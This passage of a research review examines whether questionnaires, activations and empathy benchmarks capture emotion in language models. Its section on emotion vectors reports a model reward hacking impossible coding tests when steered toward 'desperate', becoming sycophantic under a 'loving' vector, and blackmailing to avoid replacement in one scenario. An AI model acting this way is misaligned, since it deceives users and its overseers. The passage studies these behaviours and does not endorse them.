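This conclusion is more sensitive to noise than the others. Adding as much error to the models' ratings as human ratings contain raised the models' average distance to 3.76. Human groups also rated only about 7 of the roughly 17 situations for each emotion, which inflates the distances between groups. Limiting the models' ratings to the same number of situations raised their distance by about 0.4. The researchers made these corrections separately, and making both together might remove most of the remaining gap.

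### Emotion labels, personas and training

Naming the emotion in the prompt could encourage a model to describe a stock example of it, so the researchers retested the models without the labels. The separation ratios fell to between 1.47 and 2.01, compared with 1.31 for people on this comparison, so the labels accounted for roughly half of the average gap. However, people still had the labels and might also have separated the emotions less without them.

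Without the labels, a model might imagine a different emotion from the intended one. Another language model read the descriptions of what each model would feel and judged that they matched the intended emotion in only 46% to 57% of situations. They never matched when the intended emotion was contempt, and the most common substitute was frustration. These mismatches may not be mistakes, since nobody asked people to name the emotion in the unlabelled situations. In the situations that did match, the models' ratios were still 1.51 to 1.85, compared with 1.24 to 1.33 for people.

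Asking about "a person" instead of "you" made the models' answers even more categorical. Several models also judged unpleasant situations to require less effort when they happened to someone else. If this carries over to conversations, these models would underestimate how demanding a user's situation feels.

Giving models personas sometimes made their appraisals more varied, but rarely made them more like people's. Telling a model that it came from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan made no detectable difference to its appraisals. Giving it a strong personality trait, such as very low agreeableness, increased the variety of its ratings within each emotion. But in 81% of the combinations of model and personality, the ratings also moved further from people's, and a disagreeable persona moved them furthest.

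To see when the categorical pattern develops, the researchers tested six versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of training. After initial training on a large body of text, the model showed little variety within each emotion, but it separated different emotions less than people did. The separation increased most during mid-training, a stage that used a lot of reasoning material. Post-training made the model's individual answers more decisive but hardly changed the distances between emotions.

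This differs from Gemma's distress after repeated rejection, which seemed to come mostly from post-training. However, the evidence about Olmo comes from one small model, and the earliest version's results are hard to interpret because a model that gives nearly the same answer to every question would also show little variety within emotions and little separation between them.

### Connecting situations too readily

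Huang and colleagues claimed that language models cannot connect similar situations, but CoRE points towards the opposite problem.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. The earlier test required GPT-3.5-Turbo to carry an emotion over from one situation to another, whereas the prompts in *Too Categorical to be Human* name the emotion. A model could give very similar appraisals of two situations that involve guilt and still answer a later question as if neither had happened. But the older claim is misleading as a description of how newer models organize emotions, because they group situations easily and tend to miss the differences within a group.

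Those differences matter in a conversation. One person might feel guilty about lying to a friend, and another about moving a parent into a care home when there was no other way to look after them. Advice on making amends would suit the first person, but the second did nothing wrong and may need to hear that the decision was reasonable. A model that assumes guilt always involves wrongdoing would respond badly to the second person.

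The researchers warn that models may give people such generic feedback, but they measured ratings, not replies. A model might rate two situations similarly and still respond to the details when a user describes them. To test this, researchers would need to give models several accounts of the same emotion and ask the writers whether each reply fitted their case.

### Emotional norms in different cultures

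CoRE's human participants all lived in the United States, so the study can't show whether models reflect differences between cultures. *Expressing Social Emotions*, which has the same lead researcher, compares six models with 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. The human participants had rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The models answered each question 190 times as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile.

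The comparison uses two kinds of social emotion. "Engaging" emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, tie a person to others, unlike "disengaging" emotions, such as pride and anger. Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse. All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly for both groups, so they did not match European Americans' responses, even though training data contains plenty of English-language text about Americans.

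The models especially exaggerated pleasant engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings. The researchers suggest this may come from training models to be agreeable to users. If so, the models' answers partly reflect how an assistant is expected to behave, whatever persona the prompt specifies.

The models also did better on Latin American personas in English than in Spanish. The researchers checked nine patterns from the human study, adding a point for each one a model reproduced and subtracting a point for each one it significantly reversed. Switching from Spanish to English raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's total from 2 to 6 and GPT-4o-mini's from 3 to 6. The other four models improved by one to three points. Models may have learned more about Latin American culture from English text, or they may use the rating scale differently in Spanish, which would distort comparisons with personas that answer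 in English.

Changing the form of the question also changed the models' answers. In the human study, Latin Americans were more expressive overall than European Americans. Only Mistral and Qwen reproduced this when they rated each emotion separately. When the researchers asked which of two people would express an emotion more strongly, the other four models chose the Latin American more often, but Mistral and Qwen switched to the European American. Because none of the six gave the human answer in both formats, their answers are poor evidence of a settled view of either culture.

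As in CoRE, the models' answers were less varied than people's. The researchers measured this with the effective number of ratings:

**effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)**

Here, *pᵢ* is the share of answers at each point on the scale. A respondent who splits their answers evenly between 5 and 6 has an effective number of 2, and one who uses all six points equally has 6. For European Americans, the average was 4.9 for people and 2.8 for models. For Mexicans and Chileans, it was about 5.3 for people and 3.3 and 3.2, respectively, for models.

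This is a clear failing if a researcher wants 190 answers to stand in for 190 people, but it matters less in a chatbot.

Raising the temperature did not significantly change how varied most models' answers were. Qwen's answers became much more varied, but its score on the nine patterns fell from 4 to 1.

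## Can questionnaires measure emotion in a language model?

A questionnaire shows how a language model rates feelings in response to a particular wording. Treating those ratings as a measure of emotion assumes that they reflect something that lasts beyond the question and affects what the model does. If GPT-4 rates "upset" at 5 after a story about bullying, for example, it should give a similar rating when the question is worded differently, and the rest of the conversation should show some effect. Research from 2026 suggests that models' answers often predict their behaviour poorly, and that differences between models' scores can come mostly from habits in how they answer questionnaires.

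### Consistent answers and meaningful ones

Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability and validity. A reliable questionnaire gets the same answers when nothing relevant has changed. For language models, *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) describes this as consistency across time, question order and the arrangement of the answer options. A valid questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure. Answers can be reliable without being valid. If a model answers 3 to every question, for example, its answers are perfectly consistent but don't measure its mood.

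Huang and colleagues had some evidence that EmotionBench is reliable, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's average scores were similar with other prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), which has the same lead researcher, adds evidence from a personality questionnaire. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers stayed consistent when the researchers changed how they presented the questions, and varied less than people's. But half of the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested answered an anxiety questionnaire inconsistently.

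Huang and colleagues relied on other researchers' work for validity. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 tests of related qualities. A valid extraversion score, for example, should agree with other measures of extraversion. The largest models did well on this kind of check, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90, according to a review by Contreras (2026) in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Prompts that gave a model a personality also changed its later writing in the expected direction.

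This was a reasonable defence in 2023, but it concerned personality, whereas PANAS asks about feelings. Agreement between two questionnaires is also weak evidence if the same answering habit affects both.

### How habits of answering distort a score

Two such habits are well known from research on people. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, and social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good.

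Suppose a questionnaire measures how much someone worries, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). It includes the statement "I worry about things" and a reverse-keyed one, "I keep my cool", which a worrier should reject. With one statement of each kind, we can estimate the trait and the habit of agreeing separately:

**trait = 3 + (worry rating − cool rating) ÷ 2**

**agreement bias = (worry rating + cool rating) ÷ 2 − 3**

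| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Estimated worry | Estimated agreement bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worries and answers frankly | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Worries an average amount but tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Worries but wants to look calm | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Only the reverse-keyed statement distinguishes the first two respondents from each other. It doesn't expose the third, whose answers are exactly those of a calm person. Balanced questionnaires can therefore detect acquiescence but not social desirability.

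Both habits can be strong in models. Contreras cites Dorner and colleagues (2023), who found that models agreed with opposite statements by up to 1.5 points on the rating scale, and Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that models shifted their personality scores in the desirable direction by up to 1.2 standard deviations. That shift was larger in more capable models, and it grew as a model saw more questions, apparently because the model could detect that it was being tested.

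### How much of a model's profile is bias?

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered a 300-item personality questionnaire with a nearly even mix of forward- and reverse-keyed items for each of five traits. The researchers compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people.

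People who agreed with statements such as "I worry about things" tended to disagree with statements such as "I keep my cool". The correlation between their average ratings for the two kinds of statement was −0.82. For models it was +0.68, so a model that gave high ratings to one kind usually gave high ratings to the other. The correlations for the other four traits were also negative for people and positive for models. From these correlations, Meyer and colleagues calculated that bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

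Those percentages describe differences *between* models and don't mean that 81% to 90% of each answer is bias. If developers had trained all their models to have similar personalities, even a small bias could account for most of the remaining differences. But the bias was also large in absolute terms for many models, and five gave the same number for all 300 items. The ten proprietary models did better, matching the typical person's bias on two traits but showing about twice as much on two others. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased.

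Meyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could find models so reliable. They calculated how closely a model's answers to the items agreed within each of 29 personality and risk-taking measures, which included games and other tasks. Cronbach's alpha is a common summary of this agreement, and values near 1 suggest that the items measure the same thing. Alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 for measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, but agreement between items fell to about zero on balanced measures. Across the 29 measures, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and agreement was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. High alpha in a model can therefore reflect a tendency to choose high or low numbers.

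PANAS is vulnerable to this problem because neither of its two scores includes reverse-keyed items. If a model adds half a point to every rating, its default and evoked scores in EmotionBench both rise by 5 points, but the difference between them stays the same unless the model reaches the end of the scale. A constant bias therefore affects the measured reaction to a story less than it affects a comparison of the model's default mood with people's. The story could also change how the model uses the scale, in which case the bias would not fully cancel out.

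### Could bias explain GPT-4's cheerful default scores?

Acquiescence would raise scores for both positive and negative feelings, so it alone can't explain why GPT-4's default scores were close to the maximum for positive feelings and the minimum for negative ones. It better fits LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose default scores were high for both.

Social desirability is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4's scores. A respondent who chose the most flattering answer for every word would score 50 and 10, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored. GPT-4 also saw all twenty words at once, so it could easily have recognized a psychological questionnaire. Showing items together strengthened this bias in Salecha and colleagues' research.

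Social desirability bias is only a hypothesis here, and there is evidence against a simple version of it. GPT-4's positive score was about 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, twice the largest shift that Salecha and colleagues found, although their questionnaires were different. After bad situations, GPT-4 also reported far more negative emotion than people did. If social desirability explains both results, it must have favored cheerful answers in the first case and distressed answers in the second. Meyer and colleagues found little sign that social desirability explained the differences between models, but their method would miss a bias that all models shared equally.

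Another possible explanation is the wording of the test. People taking PANAS normally rate their feelings over a particular period, such as today or the past week, but the EmotionBench prompt doesn't specify one. It also requires a number from 1 to 5, so a model can't answer that the question doesn't apply to it. Contreras cites research in which major models refused to answer about 30% of the items on standard human questionnaires. A model that has to give a number might be describing how an enthusiastic assistant usually sounds, rather than trying to make a good impression.

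Researchers could separate these explanations by presenting each word in a new conversation, specifying a time period and adding a "does not apply" option. If GPT-4's scores depended on recognizing a questionnaire, they should become less extreme when it sees one word at a time. If it was describing an assistant's usual manner, the scores should stay high until it can choose "does not apply". The test would be more useful on current models.

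### Do the answers predict behaviour?

Even an unbiased questionnaire is of little use if its scores are unrelated to how a model behaves. One possible reason they might be is that human questionnaires cover things models don't do, such as going to parties. To avoid this problem, Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour that varies between models, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, always in a new conversation.

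The answers formed five highly consistent groups, with alphas of at least 0.93. Contreras then gave the models 20 ordinary requests that invited the same kinds of behaviour and collected 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Behaviour | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model ratings |
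|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People's ratings of the 25 models' behavior agreed fairly well with the judging models' ratings, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. Even for verbosity, where the match looked closer, the correlation was too uncertain to rule out zero, and models that described themselves as verbose wrote hardly any more words.

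Twenty-five models are too few to measure any one of these correlations precisely. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 to confirm a correlation of 0.40. The average correlation is more informative, because the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only 0.18. The human ratings were noisy too, but consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more if the self-reports had been accurate. The models' rankings on questions about general tendencies were also unrelated to their rankings on questions about specific scenarios, even when both covered the same behaviour. The questionnaire therefore had trouble predicting answers in another format as well as behaviour.

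More specific questions can do better. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared broad personality questions with questions about what a model intended to do, or thought about doing, in a particular task. They tested 11 models on taking risks in a card game, giving in to a majority, stating their confidence honestly, and associating groups with stereotypes. They ran each model about 54 times with different settings to see whether its behaviour changed along with its answers.

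| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a majority | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted a model's behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of 0.40 for the first three tasks. Answers to the broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. For stereotypes, however, models whose answers expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations.

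When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the models' answers were no longer linked to whether they gave in to a majority. The models still answered the questions fairly consistently, but their behaviour was different. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had been influencing the behaviour, because an intention the model had just described was still in the conversation and could affect what it did next. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clear overall link between answers and behaviour across conversations. Detailed personas made the models' answers steadier but didn't restore the link for any of the other nine.

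A similar effect may explain why models in *Outraged AI* punished unfairness more often after rating their feelings. To find out whether an emotion would have affected behaviour anyway, researchers need to measure behaviour in a separate conversation with the same story but no questionnaire.

Neither Contreras nor Kocielnik and colleagues studied emotions, but *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in them. The researchers changed the activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the models in EmotionBench, to push it towards a chosen emotion. With one method, 72.7% of the model's free writing expressed that emotion, but it chose the matching answer to a multiple-choice question about its feelings only 1.7% of the time. With another method, which changed only two of the model's layers, 50.3% of its writing expressed the emotion and it chose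 the matching answer 85.7% of the time. The first method may have disrupted the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but even then, a questionnaire can miss an emotional change that is obvious in the model's writing.

### What emotion representations do inside a model

If a model's answers are unreliable evidence, researchers can look at the activations that produce them. Sofroniew and colleagues found "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that responded to different situations that involved the same emotion. They also used steering to test whether these vectors affect behaviour. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and observing what changes.

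One experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat (known as reward hacking), for example by writing code that only worked on the test cases. Cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as researchers went from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it. Going from subtracting the "calm" vector to adding it reduced cheating from about 65% to 10%.

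Adding the "desperate" vector could make the model cheat without any visible emotion in its writing. When asked to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast, the steered model calmly worked out a shortcut that would give wrong totals for many other lists. A questionnaire depends on what a model writes, so it could easily miss this kind of influence.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" emotion vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear, while subtracting these vectors made it harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally suggested politely that this was a coincidence. With the "loving" vector added, it encouraged the belief and told the user, "Your art connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding."

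These experiments provide causal evidence that correlations between questionnaires and behaviour can't, because the researchers changed the representation and saw the behaviour change. The experiments don't show how much the vectors matter at their ordinary strength. Some evidence on this comes from a scenario in which an earlier version of the model could blackmail someone to avoid being restricted or replaced. Without any steering, the "desperate" vector was more active on the versions of the prompt that led to more blackmail. But Sofroniew and colleagues note that many other processes presumably contribute to such behaviour, and they studied only one model.

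Their results also cast doubt on whether a questionnaire measures a lasting mood. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the words the model was processing or about to write. The researchers also looked for a signal that represented a character's emotion throughout a conversation. The one they found worked on their own test dialogues but responded to little recognizable emotion in ordinary documents. A model can draw on earlier text at any point, so it may work out how "it" feels each time someone asks. Its answers could still be consistent because they would be based on the same text.

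### Does the user's emotion carry into the reply?

For empathy, the user's emotion matters as much as the model's own apparent mood. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) traced that emotion through Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. They first trained a classifier on the model's activations to identify which of ten emotions a description expressed. It was right 63.6% of the time, against 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words in the text. The activations therefore held some, but not much, information about emotion beyond the words.

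The researchers then had the model reply to 200 messages as a medical assistant. They found a direction for each emotion, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did, and measured how closely each message and reply matched the direction for the user's emotion. The average similarity fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies. It fell most for anger and fury and rose slightly for gratitude.

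In their paper's terms, the model represented the user's emotion, as cognitive empathy (working out what another person feels and why) requires, but only partly carried it into the reply. The replies may still have been empathetic, since someone who is furious about a dented car rarely needs a furious listener, and a calm reply may be right. Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't have people judge the replies. Some of the messages also gave the model little sign of the emotion they were labelled with. In one labelled "furious", the writer says only that they spent five hours baking a cake.

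Sofroniew and colleagues' results suggest another reason for the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion along almost unrelated directions. If Llama does the same, the user's anger could still be present during the reply in a form that Bollepally and colleagues' measure would miss. In Claude, the "loving" vector became more active at the start of the reply in all eight test conversations, whether the user was frightened, bored or critical. A fair test of whether a model responds to a user's emotion should therefore look for concern or reassurance in the reply as well as for the same emotion.

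### Why neither method shows felt emotion

A model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, including how they react to insults and bereavements. It could therefore learn to fill in the PANAS questionnaire much as a person would, even if it felt nothing. This makes convincing answers weak evidence of feeling. Unconvincing answers don't rule feeling out either, because the questionnaire may be a poor way to measure it in a model.

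Activations are harder to dismiss because they affect what the model does, even when its text shows no emotion. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same emotion vectors for itself, the user and fictional characters. An active "afraid" vector may mean only that the model is processing a story about a frightened person, just as a novelist can work out what a terrified character would do without being terrified. The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" because the patterns influence behaviour in some of the ways emotions influence people's, but explicitly leave open whether the model experiences anything.

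## Why do models score well on other tests of empathy?

After bad events, GPT-4 reported much stronger feelings than people did, and newer models rate two situations involving guilt as more alike than people do. Yet models often beat people on tests of emotional intelligence, and readers often prefer a model's comforting message to a person's. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. EmotionBench compares a model's answers with the average person's. An emotional-intelligence test compares them with an answer key, so a model that scores 81% where people average 56% does well even though it doesn't answer as people do. Readers of a comforting message judge only its words.

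### Tests with an answer key

Models used to do badly on such tests. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 questions in English and Chinese about understanding emotions and deciding how to act on them. The models it tested, all now old, scored well below the average person.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that models scored well on five tests that psychologists had developed for people.

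| Test | Questions | What the respondent chooses | Basis of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 44 | The most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Experts' opinions |
| STEU | 42 | The emotion someone most likely feels, or its cause | Appraisal theory |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20 | The two emotions someone feels together or in succession | Theory and earlier data |
| GECo, regulation | 28 | The two thoughts they would have in a situation at work | Research on helpful and unhelpful coping |
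| GECo, management | 20 | What they would do about another person's emotion at work | Theory of conflict management |

Six models took each test ten times: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Copilot 365. They averaged 81%. The human average of 56% comes from the studies that first validated the tests. In four of the five tests, the human participants were mostly students or in their early twenties.

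What a high score means depends on the answer key. In one STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and few people would dispute the answer "relief". The answers to the management questions are more debatable. In one, a colleague you get along well with bursts into tears because he has lost his job, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The five options represent five styles of handling conflict, such as accommodation and compromise. Each style is correct in exactly four of the 20 questions, so someone who always accommodated the other person would score 20%.

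In the two GECo tests, respondents also report what they *would* think or do. A person who honestly answers that they would brood over a boss's criticism loses points. A model has no boss and can pick the thought that psychologists recommend. The tests measure people's habits as well as their knowledge, so they may underestimate what people know.

Models may also score well because they have memorized the tests, since the full question lists for at least three of them are online. Schlegel and colleagues have some evidence against this. They asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took both an original test and its new version. The two versions were equally difficult, and people's scores on them correlated at 0.46. A model that had only memorized the old answers could hardly have written new questions that worked about as well. However, ChatGPT-4 could see the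 original questions as it wrote, and the researchers had corrected its mistakes beforehand.

### What makes a reply sound empathetic

A test with an answer key can show that a model recognizes a good response, but not that it can write one. Researchers often score free text with EPITOME, a coding scheme that Sharma and colleagues published in 2020. Raters score each reply on three features, using a three-point scale for each.

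Suppose someone writes that a colleague they trained has just got the promotion they wanted. The table shows the code for each sentence of a possible reply.

| Sentence in the reply | Feature | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry." | Emotional reaction | It expresses concern |
| "It must sting to see someone you trained get the job you'd worked for." | Interpretation | It shows an understanding of what happened and how it feels |
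| "What did your manager say about the decision?" | Exploration | It invites the person to say more |

A reply of only "That's tough, hang in there" would get some credit for emotional reaction and none for the other two. Interpretation is close to cognitive empathy, and emotional reaction expresses affective empathy, which means responding to someone's feeling with a fitting feeling of one's own. All three features are visible in the text, so a writer can score well without feeling anything, and a model can include them every time.

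Even experts find parts of the scheme hard to apply. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, measured agreement among three communication experts using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.76 for exploration but only 0.29 for interpretation. The average for the whole scheme was 0.46, which implies about 0.33 for emotional reaction. Questions are easy to spot, but whether "it must sting" shows real understanding is a matter of opinion. A high EPITOME score is therefore better evidence that a reply asks questions than that it shows understanding.

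### When readers prefer the model

*HEART* (2026) asks its human raters which of two replies is better, instead of having them apply a coding scheme. The researchers took 300 text conversations in which someone describes a problem, and stopped each one before the supporter's next message. Sixteen models and three people from a pool of twelve each wrote that message. Fifteen raters then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them. When one reply came from a model and the other from a person, raters chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, with ties making up the rest.

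The table shows some of the overall results. The win rate is the share of comparisons a source won, as judged by other language models. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, combines wins and losses into one number that accounts for the strength of the opponents.

| Source of the replies | Elo rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,612 | 86% |
| Polaris 4.0 | 1,604 | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1,562 | 70% |
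| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1,541 | 63% |
| Best of the three people | 1,510 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 1,496 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,471 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,385 | 14% |
| Supporters in the original conversations | 1,343 | 11% |

Hippocratic AI, a company that employs some of the researchers, makes Polaris, so its high position deserves some caution.

Whether models beat people depends heavily on which people they are compared with. The scores in the two human rows differ more than the scores of GPT-5 and the best of the three people. The original supporters were online workers with a little training in counselling skills, and they were not writing for this test.

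The instructions also favoured the models. The researchers told each model to respond as a supportive listener and acknowledge feelings, whereas the instructions for people emphasized a natural tone and respect for boundaries. Acknowledging feelings helps a reply sound empathetic, so part of the models' advantage may come from that instruction.

The same difference could help explain why the models used a narrower range of strategies. The researchers sorted the replies into 15 kinds of support, such as validating an emotion, offering a new perspective or suggesting options. In people's replies, the most and least common strategies differed in frequency by 60 percentage points. For the model families, the gap was 71 to 80 points, because they relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. Twelve people with different habits would also probably produce more variety than a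 few related models.

A narrow range of responses matters more when the other person resists help. The researchers rewrote 20 of the conversations so that the person seeking support was angry or sceptical. Human responders more often pointed out the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat reassurance. Leading models that had outperformed people in the ordinary conversations only matched them in these, although 20 conversations are too few for a firm conclusion.

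### Feeling empathy and expressing it

People may lose such comparisons because they don't put their empathy into words. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort a language model playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a relative with cancer. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. A judge model scored them on three helpful behaviours (encouraging the other person to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding) and three unhelpful ones (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions).

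Participants' scores on questionnaires about their general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their performance. Their ratings of how much they had empathized in a particular conversation predicted performance no better. After the conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge model rated only 9% as having done so effectively.

That last gap arose partly because the judge looked for paraphrasing, while participants rated whether they had shown that they understood the other person's pain. A friend who replies "Oh no, not again" may show understanding without paraphrasing anything. Participants also knew they were comforting a program, so they may have made less effort than they would for a friend.

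The effect of training supports the idea that expressing empathy is a separate skill. Among participants who received feedback from an AI coach after each of their first two conversations, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those without coaching. The coach taught the same six behaviours that the judge scored, so some improvement was to be expected. But when 150 other people compared pairs of conversations, they also tended to prefer the ones with higher scores.

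Chatbot users know that a machine wrote the reply, which blind raters aren't told. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people felt less heard once they learned that an empathetic message came from an AI. The words were no worse, so the source must matter too. *HEART* measures the quality of the words, so its results probably overstate how supported people would feel by a reply they knew was automated.

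Repetition could weaken the effect further. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play the supporter in the same scenarios. They measured how different each message was from the most similar message in another conversation, where 0 means identical. The average was about 0.44 for people and between 0.18 and 0.20 for the models. The most empathetic tenth of human conversations scored 0.35 to 0.38, so good support seems to involve some stock phrases even when people write it. A reader wouldn't notice the repetition in a single reply, but someone who confides in the same chatbot every week might.

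### Long conversations with guarded users

A single good message is a small part of supporting someone. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations, using 30 scenarios based on real ones. A language model plays a user with a life story, memories and particular needs. Half of these users are defensive, meaning they are slow to open up and react badly to stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel".

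At intervals, a judge model records how far the conversation has met three needs: being understood, being comforted and becoming able to act. Progress counts for more if it meets the user's greatest need:

**effective support = progress · direction of need**

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a user's needs are 2 for understanding, 6 for comfort and 3 for help with acting. Dividing each by the overall size of the need, √(2² + 6² + 3²) = 7, gives the direction. A message that provides 2 points of comfort is worth 2 × 6/7, or about 1.7, while the same amount of help with acting is worth about 0.9. Advice that provides 1 point of help with acting but reduces comfort by 2 is worth about −1.3, which is worse than saying nothing.

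The final score combines the outcome (40%), how steadily the model kept to the user's needs (40%) and how efficiently it made progress (20%). Claude 4.6 Opus scored highest with 107.2, then Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 99.8 and GPT-5.2 Pro with 97.6. GPT-4o scored only 33.7, although its single replies in *HEART* were nearly as good as the best reply from three people. A good single reply is therefore weak evidence that a model can support someone through a long conversation.

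Some models got good results slowly. ByteDance's Seed 2.0, for example, scored 104 for outcome but 60 for efficiency. Zhang and colleagues say such models get stuck in loops of validation, in which they keep acknowledging the user's feelings without helping the user move on.

No people took the test, so it is unclear whether a good human listener would score above or below 107.2. The users were also simulated, and a message that wins over a model playing a guarded person may not work on a real one. Zhang and colleagues report only a small supplementary pilot of human review.

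### Recognizing an emotion and responding to it

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the models with the most correct answers about emotions did not also write the best messages, which suggests that knowledge of emotions does not lead directly to good replies. Their test, FACET, has 480 items, each in English and Chinese. Of these, 300 have set answers and cover five skills: identifying open emotions, identifying hidden ones, predicting emotions, choosing a tactful response and judging how serious a crisis is. The other 180 ask for a reply to someone with a problem, and a judge model compares the replies in pairs to produce Elo ratings.

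| Model | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, Chinese | Reply rating, English | Reply rating, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 64% | 1,041 | 1,088 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 63% | 949 | 825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 58% | 1,079 | 994 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 50% | 54% | 1,080 | 1,252 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 58% | 1,089 | 975 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 52% | 1,263 | 1,214 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% | 56% | 1,164 | 1,054 |
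| GLM-4.5 | 44% | 47% | 1,150 | 997 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 47% | 891 | 996 |

From these figures, the correlation between correct answers and reply ratings is −0.08 in English and −0.25 in Chinese. Nine models are too few to establish a negative link, but there is no sign of a positive one.

GPT-5 is the most striking case. It ranked second of the nine models on correct answers in both languages, but eighth and ninth on replies. It still had the second-highest rating for helping users manage their emotions in English. Its low rankings came mainly from how natural its replies sounded and how well their tone matched the user's. In one Chinese item, a woman describes an anniversary dinner for which her husband arrived late and without a gift. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and lists of options.

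Models scored lowest on questions about hidden emotions. In one conversation, Mary discovers that her husband has been deleting his messages with an ex-girlfriend, and remarks that since the two are chatting so happily, perhaps she should leave them to it. The expected answer is dissatisfaction or anger. In English, no model got more than 38.3% of these questions right, while the best score for openly expressed emotions was 60.3%.

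The scoring makes these percentages hard to interpret. Models had to choose from 62 emotions, and only an exact match with the experts' answer counted. In another example, most models called a junior employee's reaction "grievance", while the experts had chosen aversion or dissatisfaction. Some of the tactful responses scored as correct are debatable too. When a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything unusual about the groom, who has been behaving promiscuously, the correct answer is to advise postponing the wedding if her doubts persist. Many people might prefer the option of suggesting that she talk to the groom. Lv and colleagues publish no human scores, so it isn't clear that people would do better than the models.

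### Hearing how someone feels

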